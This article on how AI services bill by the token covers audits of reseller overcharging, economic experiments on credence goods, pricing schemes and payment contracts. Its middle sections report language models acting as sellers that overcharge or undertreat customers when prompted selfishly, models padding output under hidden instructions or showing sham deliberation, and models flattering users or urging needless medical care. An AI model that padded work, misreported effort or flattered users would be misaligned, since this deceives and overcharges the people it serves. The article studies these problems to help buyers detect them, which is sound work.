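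Differences in how the models normally answer may explain some of the flags. None of the four services selling GPT-4o mini was above zero, while seven of the other 11 reached the threshold. If the seven flags had fallen at random among the 15 services, all four GPT-4o mini services would have avoided them only about 5% of the time. GPT-4o mini is an older model that doesn't reason before it answers. The newer models can, so they may already do their working out of sight or show it without being asked, and asking for it would then add little to the visible answer. The audit also assumes that the buyer can see all the output they are billed for, which is often untrue of reasoning models.

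Six of the seven flagged services scored exactly 3, so a threshold of 4 would have left only one flagged. The audit would also flag an honest model about a third of the time if its answers grew by less than 60% on just one question in ten. The researchers set the threshold using open-weight models, and GPT-5.4 mini may well respond differently.

Sending the same 40 requests to OpenAI's own API would help show whether the resellers caused the flags. If GPT-5.4 mini scored 3 there too, the flags would be little evidence against the resellers. A score of 0 would give reason to suspect them, though they might have swapped in another model rather than lengthened the answers. Until someone makes that comparison, the seven flags are a reason to test those services further but only weak evidence that any of them pads its output.

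### What a buyer can do now

Even without a reliable audit of hidden reasoning, buyers can make several simpler checks, each of which catches different problems.

| Check | Wrong price or sum | Tokens never produced | Real but needless tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the bill from logs | Yes | No | No |
| Count the visible text with the model's tokenizer | No | In visible text only | No |
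| Send the same request to another seller | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Repeat the job at lower effort | No | No | Yes |
| Limit output and spending | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |

The easiest check is to recalculate the bill. For every request, the buyer keeps the prompt, answer, settings, model name, time and usage record, along with a copy of the price list. It can then work out the cost line by line, as for the coding session earlier, and compare the total with the charge. OpenAI's usage records include cached tokens in the input total, while Anthropic's list them separately. A buyer who treats the two alike will get the expected cost wrong and may accuse an honest provider of overcharging.

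*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports this calculation for ten gateways, services that sell models from several companies through one API. For GPT-4o, eight gateways charged what their own token counts and published prices implied. The other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%. The researchers found no disclosure of such practices in the gateways' public documents. This is evidence of actual overcharging, which most research on token billing lacks, but it doesn't show whether the cause was dishonesty, an outdated price list or a faulty billing program.

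A bill that adds up can still contain too many tokens. One of the eight gateways whose charges matched reported 82% more output tokens than OpenAI's own API did for the same prompts. It may have overstated the count, lengthened the answers or run a different model, and recalculating the bill can't show which of these happened.

### Comparing the count with another seller's

A buyer who uses a reseller can send the same request to the developer's own API and compare the token counts. Input tokens are the best place to start because the buyer knows exactly what it sent. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests.

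On one question for Astra, the official API counted 36 input tokens and three resellers counted about 4,400. Nearly all the extra tokens were cached, and the number was almost the same each time. This is consistent with the resellers adding a long set of instructions to every request, but they could also have changed the count. The reseller with the largest surplus appeared to run requests through a coding program that adds its own text.

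The study also checked whether customers paid for the extra tokens. Six resellers let the researchers read the account balance before and after the tests, and at all six it fell by exactly the amount calculated from the reported tokens and listed prices. One of the six was among the five with large surpluses, so its customers did pay for the extra input. At the cached rate for Claude Opus 5.5, even 60,000 extra tokens add only 1.2 cents to a request, but that comes to $12,000 over a million requests.

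Some discrepancies favoured the buyer. Three resellers reported between 97 and 355 fewer input tokens than the official API for Opus, which suggests that some differences come from how services count tokens. Wu and colleagues also compared the resellers' answers with official ones. When they repeated this comparison 11 to 18 days later, their verdict changed for 7 of the 35 combinations of reseller and model. A buyer should therefore repeat a test, with fresh results from the official API, before acting on it.

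One comparison of output is not enough, because length varies so much between runs. The buyer needs as many runs with each seller as it would need for each setting when testing reasoning effort.

A company that buys directly from the developer can't check its bill against the official count, because the bill already uses that count. It can send the same tasks to another host of the model, such as Amazon's cloud for Claude, and compare the counts. A difference would be worth investigating, but matching counts would not rule out padding that the developer trained into the model. To look for that padding, the company has to repeat some jobs at lower effort.

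### Limits and contract terms

Output limits protect a buyer who can't tell whether the output was necessary. Chen and colleagues note that these limits cap the cost but don't reveal whether a provider has inflated it. A buyer can use its own logs to set the limit for each type of task slightly above the length of nearly all successful runs. A lower limit risks cutting off the hardest jobs before they produce an answer. Agents also need a limit on the number of steps and retries.

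Large customers can ask for better evidence in the contract, much as companies give their law firms billing guidelines. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, describe a billing system called TokenProv that offers a useful model for such terms. Before the work begins, the customer signs a policy that sets out:

- which providers and models the seller may use, and how it may alter a request
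- how it counts tokens and which price list applies
- the maximum number of tokens, attempts and retries, and the maximum spending
- whether the customer pays for failed calls
- how long the seller keeps its records and how quickly it must answer an audit.

The provider then issues a signed receipt for every call it accepts, and an auditor matches each call to exactly one receipt. Without this matching, a bill could be wrong even when every receipt is genuine. If a reseller counts an expensive call twice and leaves out a cheap one, the number of calls is right but the total is too high.

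In tests on five models, the system with signed receipts added 54 to 66 milliseconds per request, so speed is not a major obstacle. A signature stops the provider from changing its figures later, but it doesn't show that they were accurate in the first place. For stronger assurance, Du and colleagues have the provider run the model on protected hardware that certifies which program ran, or supply a mathematical proof of the computation. Either would require much more cooperation from the provider than a receipt does.

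None of this would stop a provider from billing accurately for needless work. A customer could therefore also ask the provider to disclose any instructions it adds to requests, and to give notice before changing the tokenizer or the default effort setting, so the customer can measure what the change costs. A small buyer probably can't negotiate such terms, but it can check which of them each provider already offers before choosing a provider.

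## Whether models themselves pad or overcharge

A company can overcharge for tokens even if its model does nothing wrong. A host can misreport tokens, as *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* describes, just by changing a number on the bill. The model receives no money, so billing can affect what it writes only through training, a deployer's instructions, or information in its prompt or training data about who earns more when it does more.

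Common training methods lengthen output regardless of price, so the effect of billing on training is hard to isolate. Researchers can more easily study the effect of instructions and information by changing a prompt and comparing the results. Economists have already run similar experiments on people.

### People who can cheat unseen

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, had 936 participants play customers and sellers. Each customer had a problem that was equally likely to be small or big. A cheap repair cost the seller 2 points and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 points and fixed both kinds. A successful repair was worth 10 points to the customer. The seller posted a price for each repair, and the customer decided whether to buy without knowing which repair they needed. The seller then saw the problem, carried out one repair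 and charged one of the two prices.

A seller could cheat in three ways. Undertreatment meant doing the cheap repair on a big problem, which left the problem unsolved. Overtreatment, the closest equivalent of padding, meant doing the expensive repair on a small problem. Overcharging, which resembles misreporting, meant doing the cheap repair and charging for the expensive one.

The researchers varied two rules. Liability required the seller to fix the problem, and verifiability required the seller to charge for the repair actually done. They also varied whether sellers competed and whether customers could recognise them from one round to the next, which made 16 versions of 16 rounds each. The table covers the versions with anonymous sellers and no competition. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved.

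| | Neither rule | Liability | Verifiability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who bought | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Undertreatment | 53% | Impossible | 60% | Impossible |
| Overtreatment | 6% | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Overcharging | 88% | 75% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Efficiency | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |

In theory, either liability or verifiability should have been enough to make the market efficient. In practice only liability did, because under verifiability sellers who could no longer overcharge kept providing less than customers needed. Competition lowered prices but did not raise efficiency when neither rule applied. Sellers also differed greatly. With neither rule, 13 of 48 sellers did the cheap repair and charged the high price in every round, while 27% always did the repair the customer needed.

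The low rates of overtreatment give token buyers little reassurance, because extra work was rarely profitable in this game. The most common prices were 6 for the cheap repair and 8 for the expensive one. At those prices, the seller earned 4 from the cheap repair, or 6 if it charged the expensive price for it, and only 2 from the expensive repair.

Under verifiability, overtreatment became more common as the cheap repair became less profitable. When sellers charged 7 for the cheap repair and 8 for the expensive one, nobody overtreated. At prices of 4 and 8, where both repairs earned 2, the rate was 38%, though this figure is based on few sales because sellers seldom chose such prices. A provider charging by the token has a stronger incentive to supply more than is needed than any of these sellers had, since each extra token adds to its profit when it has spare capacity.

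### Taxi drivers in Athens

Taxi drivers paid by the meter also earn more for a longer trip. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013), five undercover passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes in Athens. They took turns playing three roles, which *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) describes. The "local" named the destination in Greek. The "non-local" added that he didn't know the city. The "foreigner" said the same in English, which suggested that he didn't know the fare rules either.

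Drivers hardly ever took locals on detours. Their detours with both kinds of outsider were about twice as long on average. They also overcharged about one foreigner in five for the distance driven, compared with around 5% of Greek-speaking passengers. How rich the passenger looked made no clear difference, and most drivers were honest with everybody.

All these drivers used a meter, so the experiment can't show whether a flat fare would have prevented the detours. But it does show that drivers with the same incentive treated passengers differently depending on what the passengers seemed able to check. An API buyer who can't read the reasoning or count its tokens is in a similar position to the foreign passenger.

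### Models in the seller's place

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all four sellers and all four customers in a one-round version of the repair game. Erlei prompted one group of sellers to maximise their own payoff, another to care only about fairness, and a third to maximise the total payoff of seller and customer. A fourth group received no objective.

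The model cheated whenever the rules allowed if it had no objective or had its own payoff as the goal. It was much more honest when the goal was fairness or total payoff, but not under every rule. With fairness as the goal, it still undertreated half the customers with big problems under verifiability. With total payoff as the goal, it overcharged 92% of the time under liability. Overcharging moves money from customer to seller without changing the total, so this goal gave the model no reason to avoid it.

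In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the game with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and added versions lasting 16 rounds. The table compares these longer games with Dulleck and colleagues' results for people. In all of these games, sellers competed and customers could not recognise individual sellers.

| Seller | Undertreatment, neither rule | Overcharging, neither rule | Undertreatment, verifiability | Efficiency, neither rule | Efficiency, verifiability |
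|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 79% | 53% | 13% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 62% | 100% | 47% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 99% | 97% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 4% | 0% | 89% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 7% | 3% | 87% | 95% |

One sentence in the prompt cut undertreatment from almost every case to almost none. The 62% is the least certain figure in the table, because Erlei and Meub write elsewhere that the model nearly always intended to overcharge when it was given no objective.

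Verifiability more than doubled efficiency among people but lowered it when GPT-5.1 sellers had no objective. Those sellers still undertreated every customer, and customers played by the same model kept buying because prices were low. Erlei and Meub tested liability only in the one-round game. With liability, every customer bought and every problem was fixed, but sellers with a selfish goal or no goal still overcharged when they could.

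GPT-5.1 overtreated far more often when its goal was fairness than when its goal was its own payoff. Suppose the prices are 3 and 7 and the problem is small. The cheap repair leaves the customer with 7 points and the seller with 1, while the expensive repair leaves them with 3 and 1. The second result is more equal, but only because the customer paid 4 extra points for work they didn't need. A model can therefore do unnecessary work to meet a goal unrelated to revenue.

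These rates don't measure the share of real customers that a model would cheat. Both studies told the model to pretend to be a participant, stay in character and find a strategy. They called the two sides Player A and Player B and avoided moral language. Selfish play is a normal response to such a game, and even the version without an objective presented the model as a player with its own payoff.

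Erlei ran a further experiment with real stakes. The prompt told Claude that the person it was playing for would keep its earnings, and that its choices would affect other people's pay. With neither rule in force, Claude still did the cheap repair and charged the high price every time. But the prompt also told it to care only about its own side's payoff. The result is good evidence that the model would follow a selfish instruction at a real person's expense, but it doesn't show that the model would cheat without one.

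Claude cheated much more than the human sellers Erlei recruited online, but hardly more than those in the laboratory. The online group was about 300 Americans who played the seller in the one-round game, and only 15% to 20% of them overcharged. In the laboratory, the rate was 88% when neither rule applied.

When Erlei let human sellers hand their decisions to the model and choose its goal, most did. The two most popular goals by far were total payoff and the seller's own payoff. When customers could see which goal a seller had chosen, they avoided the selfish sellers and the market became much more efficient. This gain disappeared when the goals were hidden.

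These games apply most directly to an agent that diagnoses a fault, quotes a price and sends the invoice. A model answering questions through an API doesn't set the price per token or count the tokens, so it can pad but not overcharge. A deployer that wants padding can instruct the model to add it. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a single hidden instruction made an answer more than 13 times as long.

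### Telling a model about money

A harder question is whether a model does more work when given information about who earns what, but no instruction to act on it. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a grid and copying distorted text. Two of the five prompt versions offered a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer, two ruled out any payment, and one didn't mention money.

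Average accuracy was between 68.1% and 68.6% in all five versions. Each version produced 3,680 answers, with 20 attempts per task, so the study would probably have detected a change of more than two or three percentage points.

But accuracy is a poor measure of effort on some of these tasks. Every model could already do the addition perfectly, and extra effort may not help a model that misreads a grid. The bonus also differed from per-token pricing in that it rewarded correct answers rather than long ones.

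Belotti and colleagues explain the result by saying that models have no effort to adjust, because each request triggers a fixed computation. The computation is roughly fixed for a single token, but a reasoning model can write 500 tokens or 5,000 before it answers. The researchers recorded how many tokens the models used but did not report whether the promise of money changed the number. Their records could only partly answer that question, because they capped each response at 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, so a large increase would not have shown up in full.

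*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) comes closer to testing a seller's incentive, because the operator earned the money. GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended tickets for a booking site that received a commission on sponsored ones. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most seven percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased that share by about 80 points.

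The size of the operator's reward therefore hardly affected GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations, but the model did recommend sponsored tickets to most customers who could afford them. It is a very old model, and a newer one might make more use of the information. Instructions had a clearer effect, as in the repair games. A system instruction to serve only the customer lowered the share of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26% for the later GPT-4o.

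Models also recommend too much medical care when nobody mentions payment. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that most models advised escalating care unnecessarily more often than physicians did. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed models for care they didn't need. The models gave in to 44% of requests for a CT scan and 27% of requests for opioids.

The study suggests that opioids cause immediate, vivid harm, while the harm from a needless scan is delayed and diffuse. Two cents of needless reasoning is more like the needless scan. A doctor who was paid per scan and behaved like these models would look greedy, but the models earned nothing. A researcher would have to show that a model's excess grows when the billing changes before blaming billing for it.

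### The missing experiment

A direct test would give one model the same tasks under three prompts: one stating that the user pays the operator for every token, one stating that the user pays a flat monthly fee, and one that doesn't mention payment. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

The researcher would record accuracy and the number of reasoning tokens, visible tokens and tool calls. After each task, the researcher would also ask the model how much of its work was necessary and whether the user should pay for more, then check the reply by running the task again at lower effort. A claim that the task needed 10,000 tokens would be false if the model solved it just as often with 3,000. The researcher could then test whether false claims were more common under the first prompt.

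The output might get shorter under the first prompt if the model treated the bill as a reason to save the user money. Or it might change equally under both billing prompts because they add a sentence about business. A fourth prompt with an irrelevant fact about the company, such as where it has its offices, would help separate the effect of billing from the effect of adding such a sentence. The prompt that doesn't mention payment isn't entirely neutral, because training data contain price lists. An odd remark about billing could also make the test recognizable, so it would be better placed within a longer description of the company.

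The test would cost $54 at Smékal's 12 cents a run, assuming 150 runs of each of the three prompts, which is usually enough to detect a 10% difference in cost. If costs were similar across the prompts, the researcher could conclude that information about billing had no large effect on that model, but the developer might still have trained it to write too much.

The closest published experiment used praise instead of money. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B arithmetic and date problems, with prompts that praised either caution or confident, concise answers. When the prompt praised caution, the model's hidden reasoning was about 546 characters (very roughly 140 tokens) longer, and its visible answers were shorter. It also hedged in 13% to 17% of its answers, compared with 4% under the other prompt, and made four confident errors instead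 of eight.

Telling a model what earns approval can thus change how much hidden text it writes. But each version had only 24 runs per reasoning setting, and the prompts told the model what kind of answer to give, which a plain statement about who pays would not do.

### Whether long answers hide doubt

An unsure model may write at length, and the reader may take the length as a sign of care. But long attempts tend to be less accurate, as Wang and Reid found, partly because models write more when an attempt is going badly.

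*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found a similar but weak pattern when models played games such as spelling contests and the board game Tak. Across 88 model-game pairs, the correlation between tokens used and share of matches won was −0.28, so length accounted for only about 8% of the variation in success. GPT-4o won most often, and on most games it used 30% to 50% fewer tokens than its closest open-weight rival. Some games are both longer and harder than others, which could explain part of the correlation even if no model was unsure.

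A reader therefore can't use length to tell whether a model is uncertain. In the praise experiment, caution was associated with longer hidden reasoning but shorter visible answers, so the buyer paid for reasoning that the reader never saw.

Flattery can also be short. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict online. Other users had judged them all to be in the wrong. Responses that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. Telling people they behaved badly probably takes more explanation than agreeing with them.

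Displayed reasoning is also poor proof of effort. In one of five methods for lengthening answers, Chen and colleagues trained the model on examples that placed the same block of text before the ordinary answer to every question. Because the block never changed, it could not contain work on any particular question. A model trained this way can show a page of apparent deliberation that contributed little or nothing to its answer.

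It is less clear how much such a display misleads people. Some of Soumik's AI judges preferred padded answers, but human readers may react differently, and the judges rated answers rather than reasoning. An experiment could show people the same answer with no reasoning, a short explanation or a long one, and ask how likely it was to be right and what they would pay for it. If the long version raised both figures even though the answer was the same, displayed reasoning would be helping to sell unnecessary tokens.

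### What brevity can remove

Asking a model for a short answer often works. In *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026), a plain instruction to be brief cut the output of three small models by 45% on average, with reductions ranging from 17.5% for Mistral-7B to 68.4% for Qwen2.5-3B. The study also tested a method that makes the model write concisely from the start. Its answers scored 8.04 for quality, compared with 6.46 for ordinary answers cut off to save the same number of tokens, or 6.82 when the cut came at the end of a sentence. A low output limit is therefore a bad substitute for asking the model to be brief.

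Caveats are an obvious thing to cut, and some should be. Borisov and colleagues count generic caveats as padding, along with restating the question and opening with "Great question!" A reminder to consult a professional at the end of every answer gives the reader no information about that answer, but a note that a dose assumes healthy kidneys might prevent an injury. A penalty on length applies about equally to both, because they add about the same number of tokens.

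Lamparth and colleagues tested what such a penalty does in training. They trained a small Llama model to score well with a reward model, after subtracting an amount for length:

adjusted reward = reward − *λ* × (number of tokens / 100).

They set *λ* to 0, 4 or 8 and repeated each training run four times.

| | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
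| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer carried more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Correct answers to open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses by a sixth, but the model became more confident and got more open-ended questions wrong. Its stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. A developer could easily have missed this, because accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused these problems.

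Lamparth and colleagues measured stated confidence, not missing caveats, but they note that a length penalty discourages hedging. They reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases such as the preference for length and found no measurements of confidence in the models trained with them. Other developers may therefore have made their models overconfident in the same way without noticing. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so a larger model might be affected less. A gentler method may also do less harm. For example, the brevity bonus that Lee and colleagues tested left average accuracy in mathematics almost unchanged.

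Telling a finished model to be brief may affect its caveats differently than training it to be brief. A buyer can test the instruction's effect on a few hundred questions from its own work that have known answers, asking each question with and without the instruction. It should count both the tokens saved and the wrong answers that came without a warning. If there are more of these wrong answers with the instruction, the buyer can ask for a short answer plus one sentence on anything that might make it wrong, and run the test again. At $20 per million tokens, a 30-token warning adds 60 cents to the cost of a thousand answers.

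## Choosing what to pay for

A buyer who doesn't want to pay for needless tokens can pay for something else, such as a month's access, a finished task or a successful result. Each of these removes the seller's reason to pad output but gives it a reason to do something else the buyer may not want.

The schemes differ mainly in how they divide two risks between the buyer and the seller. Under token pricing, the buyer bears both the risk that a task may need more computing than expected and the risk that the result may be wrong.

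| Payment | What earns the seller more | Who pays if the task runs long | Who pays if the result is wrong | How someone can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the token | More tokens | Buyer | Buyer | Seller pads |
| Subscription with a quota | Less computing per subscriber | Seller, up to the quota | Buyer | Seller cuts reasoning, uses a cheaper model or tightens limits |
| Credits | More credits per job | Buyer | Buyer | Seller changes what a credit buys |
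| Fixed price per task | Finishing quickly | Seller | Buyer | Seller stops early or avoids hard tasks; buyer packs several jobs into one |
| By outcome | More results that count as successes | Seller | Seller, if the checker notices | Seller picks easy cases or stretches the definition of success; buyer denies real successes |

### What AI companies charge for

Gupta (2026), in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, used only AI companies' public pages to record how they charged in mid-September 2026. The main sample was Forbes's 2026 list of 50 leading AI companies. Gupta counted OpenAI and Anthropic twice each, once for the API and once for the chat app, which made 52 offerings. Of these, 23 published no price. The other 29 charged as follows.

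| Main way of charging | Offerings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription with a usage quota | 16 | 55% |
| Metered use, billed afterwards | 7 | 24% |
| Prepaid credits | 2 | 7% |
| Price per user plus extra for heavy use | 2 | 7% |
| Flat price per user | 1 | 3% |
| By outcome | 1 | 3% |

The two offerings with prepaid credits are OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs, which still charge by the token but collect the money in advance. Some products fit more than one row, so the share of quota subscriptions ranges from 41% to 65% under other reasonable classifications. The census counts products rather than revenue, so it doesn't show that most spending on AI goes through subscriptions. In a separate sample of 14 cloud platforms, 12 charged mainly by use.

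Buyers often can't tell how large a quota is. Gupta found 19 quota subscriptions across all the samples, and the pricing pages for 10 of them, including ChatGPT and Claude, didn't specify how the quota worked. Other companies state the quota in credits, a unit each company defines for itself. If a company raises the credits needed for a video from 10 to 12, an allowance of 600 credits covers 50 videos instead of 60 for the same monthly price.

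### Less reasoning for the same fee

Suppose a subscriber pays a flat $20 a month and uses 2 million output tokens, which cost the company $12 at the illustrative $6 per million used earlier, so the company earns $8. If it shortens the model's reasoning enough to cut output by a quarter, it earns $11 per subscriber, and it makes more in total unless more than 27% of such subscribers leave.

A heavier user who uses 3 million tokens earns the company only $2, and the same cut would raise that to $6.50. The company is therefore most tempted to do too little for its heaviest users. The temptation also peaks when its chips are full, because it can use the saved capacity for other customers, while padding is most profitable when the chips are idle.

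Anthropic and OpenAI have both reduced reasoning in products they sell by subscription, and both have published accounts of it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that on 4 March 2026 the company lowered the default effort in its coding agent, Claude Code, from "high" to "medium". At the higher setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits.

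Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to adjust the setting, but most people stayed on the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. By mid-April, Fortune (2026) was reporting that Anthropic could lose some of its goodwill among developers because of the anger. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) treats this episode as preliminary evidence that AI systems and their providers act to raise profit. The timing fits that reading, as does the fact that the change affected Claude Code but not the API, where customers pay for every token. But Anthropic announced the change inside the product, and lower effort also made subscribers' usage allowances last longer. That may have helped subscribers who often hit their limit, though those who never did could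 only lose quality. The episode shows that a company reduced reasoning in a subscription product, but it doesn't establish that cost was the motive.

Two other changes in the same account caused trouble. From 26 March, a bug made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning at every turn in some sessions, which made it forgetful. The bug also stopped caching from working properly, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

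Then on 16 April Anthropic told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of internal testing. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. A subscriber would have had little chance of noticing the drop. A buyer would need to test the model on about 1,800 tasks before the change and as many after it to reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87%.

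OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) record similar adjustments. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time at the "Standard" and "Light" settings because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It also shortened "Extended" by mistake, so people who had chosen longer reasoning received less of it until OpenAI restored the setting 25 days later. API customers can check their usage records for such a change in reasoning tokens, but ChatGPT subscribers don't get an itemised count.

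ChatGPT used to pass some harder questions to a reasoning model automatically. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped this for free users and users of Go, its cheapest paid plan, though they could still select reasoning themselves. OpenAI said the change was "to maximize choice." That seems unlikely to be the whole reason, because more expensive plans later got a switch to turn the automatic feature on or off, which offers more choice than removing it.

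Since March 2026, paying subscribers who reach their limit on a reasoning model have received answers from a smaller one. A September update to voice conversations moved Go subscribers to the smaller voice model and stopped switching Plus and Pro subscribers to it when they reached their limit.

Tighter usage limits are the most visible way for a provider to supply less. Gupta's timeline includes Anthropic's July 2025 announcement of weekly limits for Claude subscribers, aimed at heavy users of Claude Code. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, and let subscribers to Max, its most expensive plan, buy more usage at API rates. A published limit is easier to accept than an unannounced cut in reasoning, because subscribers can see when they have reached it.

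### When every request costs the same

Coding tools have already tried something close to a fixed price per task. The code editor Cursor included 500 requests a month in its $20 Pro plan, with requests to some models counting double. On 16 June 2025, Cursor replaced this allowance with $20 worth of use at API prices. Willison (2025), in *Cursor*, quotes the company's explanation that its hardest requests cost at least ten times as much as simple ones.

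Many customers learned about Cursor's pricing change from their bills. Cursor (2025) apologised for explaining it badly and offered full refunds for unexpected charges up to 4 July. "Unlimited usage" had applied only when customers let Cursor choose the model. One customer replied that they had thought everything was unlimited, so they had carelessly fed the model huge amounts of text and told it to "try harder". They had never come close to the old limit of 500 requests. Buyers also waste tokens when somebody else pays the bill.

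The typical customer may have lost little. Another customer quotes an estimate from Cursor that the new allowance covered about 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4 or 550 to Google's Gemini. The old allowance would have covered 250 Sonnet requests or 500 Gemini requests, if each Gemini request counted as one. But Cursor's estimate is an average, so it is a poor guide for a customer whose requests are ten times the usual size.

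GitHub followed a year later with Copilot, its coding assistant. GitHub (2026) explains that a quick question and a coding session lasting several hours could cost a user the same, and that it had been paying much of the difference itself. From 1 June 2026, Copilot charged by the token at each model's published API rates. The monthly prices stayed the same, and the $10 plan now included $10 of credits. The tokens for the coding session in the first section cost about 35 cents, so at the same rates $10 would pay for 28 such sessions.

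Under the old plan, a customer who ran out of requests could switch to a cheaper model. GitHub ended this, so customers now either pay more or stop. It showed them a preview of their new bills a month ahead, and let companies set budgets and share unused credits among their staff. Customers who had paid for a year in advance kept the old system until their plans ran out, but GitHub made each use of a model count for more requests, so their payment covered less use.

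A fixed price is hardest to set for agents, because nobody can predict a task's cost well. Bai and colleagues asked models to estimate their own token use before they tried to fix software bugs. The estimates were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39. Human experts' estimates of how long a programmer would need were not much better guides to token use. For 6.7% of the bugs expected to take under 15 minutes, the models used more tokens than for the average bug expected to take over an hour.

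A seller with thousands of tasks can average out unexpected costs in a way that a buyer with ten cannot, so the seller is better placed to bear the risk, provided it gets a fair mixture of tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and cost $0.10 to run, half are hard and cost $0.70, and the seller charges a flat $0.50 per task. Buyers who can recognise an easy task will run it through a token-billed API for a few cents more than $0.10 and bring the seller only the hard ones. The seller then loses $0.20 on each of these, and must raise its price above $0.70, turn hard tasks away or stop working on them early.

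### A contract that makes careful work pay

Under a fixed price per task, the seller earns as much for bad work as for good. Token pricing has the same weakness when a provider secretly uses a cheaper model. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare organisation that pays for the best model to summarise medical notes. The provider could send some of the notes to a cheaper model, and the client would attribute any poor summaries to chance.

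One proposed remedy is a contract that ties payment to quality. The buyer announces in advance what it will pay for each quality score. The provider then chooses a model and produces the text, a checker scores it, and the buyer pays the announced amount. The checker might be a set of tests for computer code or an AI judge for a summary.

Take a task that a provider can do in two ways. Careful work costs it $0.40 and passes the check 90% of the time. Cheap work costs $0.10 and passes 60% of the time. If the buyer pays *t* for a pass and nothing for a failure, the provider earns at least as much from careful work when

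0.90*t* − 0.40 ≥ 0.60*t* − 0.10, which means *t* ≥ 0.30 / 0.30 = $1.00.

The payment must be at least the difference in cost divided by the difference in pass rates, regardless of how hard the task is. If careful work passed only 50% of the time and cheap work 20%, the buyer would still have to pay $1.00 for a pass. In tests on programming tasks, Saig and colleagues also found that the payment depended on the models' success rates relative to each other, not on difficulty.

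If the checker wrongly passes half of all failures, careful work passes 95% of the time and low-effort work passes 80% of the time. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 15, so the payment has to double.

| | Accurate checker | Checker that passes half of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work passes | 90% | 95% |
| Cheap work passes | 60% | 80% |
| Payment needed for a pass | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Average payment per task | $0.90 | $1.90 |
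| Provider's average profit | $0.50 | $1.50 |

Saig and colleagues prove that finding the best contract of this kind is equivalent to designing the best statistical test for telling the good model from cheaper ones. With the accurate checker, the test passes cheap work 60% of the time and fails careful work 10% of the time, so the error rates add up to 70%. The payment is the difference in cost divided by one minus the sum of the error rates, or $0.30 / (1 − 0.70) = $1.00. With the faulty checker, the error rates add up to 85%, and the same formula gives $2.00.

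Careful work is expensive for the buyer even when the checker is accurate, because the average payment is more than twice what the work costs the provider. The buyer could instead accept cheap work and pay about 17 cents for each pass, just enough to cover the provider's costs. Per hundred tasks, careful work produces 30 more correct results and costs the buyer $80 more, so it is the better choice only if a correct result is worth more than $2.67. With the faulty checker, that threshold rises to $6.00.

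Penalties would make the contract much cheaper. If the buyer paid $0.50 for a pass and the provider paid back $0.50 for a failure, careful work would bring in $0.40 on average and cheap work $0.10, exactly what each costs the provider. The provider would then have no reason to prefer cheap work, and slightly larger amounts would make careful work the better choice, at a small profit. Saig and colleagues rule out penalties by assuming that money flows only from buyer to provider, as it usually does. A large customer may be able to negotiate refunds larger than the price of the failed task.

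The buyer seldom knows what the work costs the provider, but an upper limit is enough to set the payment. If the difference might be as much as $0.35, a payment of $1.17 is safe. On the benchmarks that Saig and colleagues tested, allowing for this uncertainty made the contracts only slightly more expensive. For conversations scored by an AI judge, the buyer under the best contract paid nothing for a poor answer, a standard amount for most answers and a bonus for an exceptional one.

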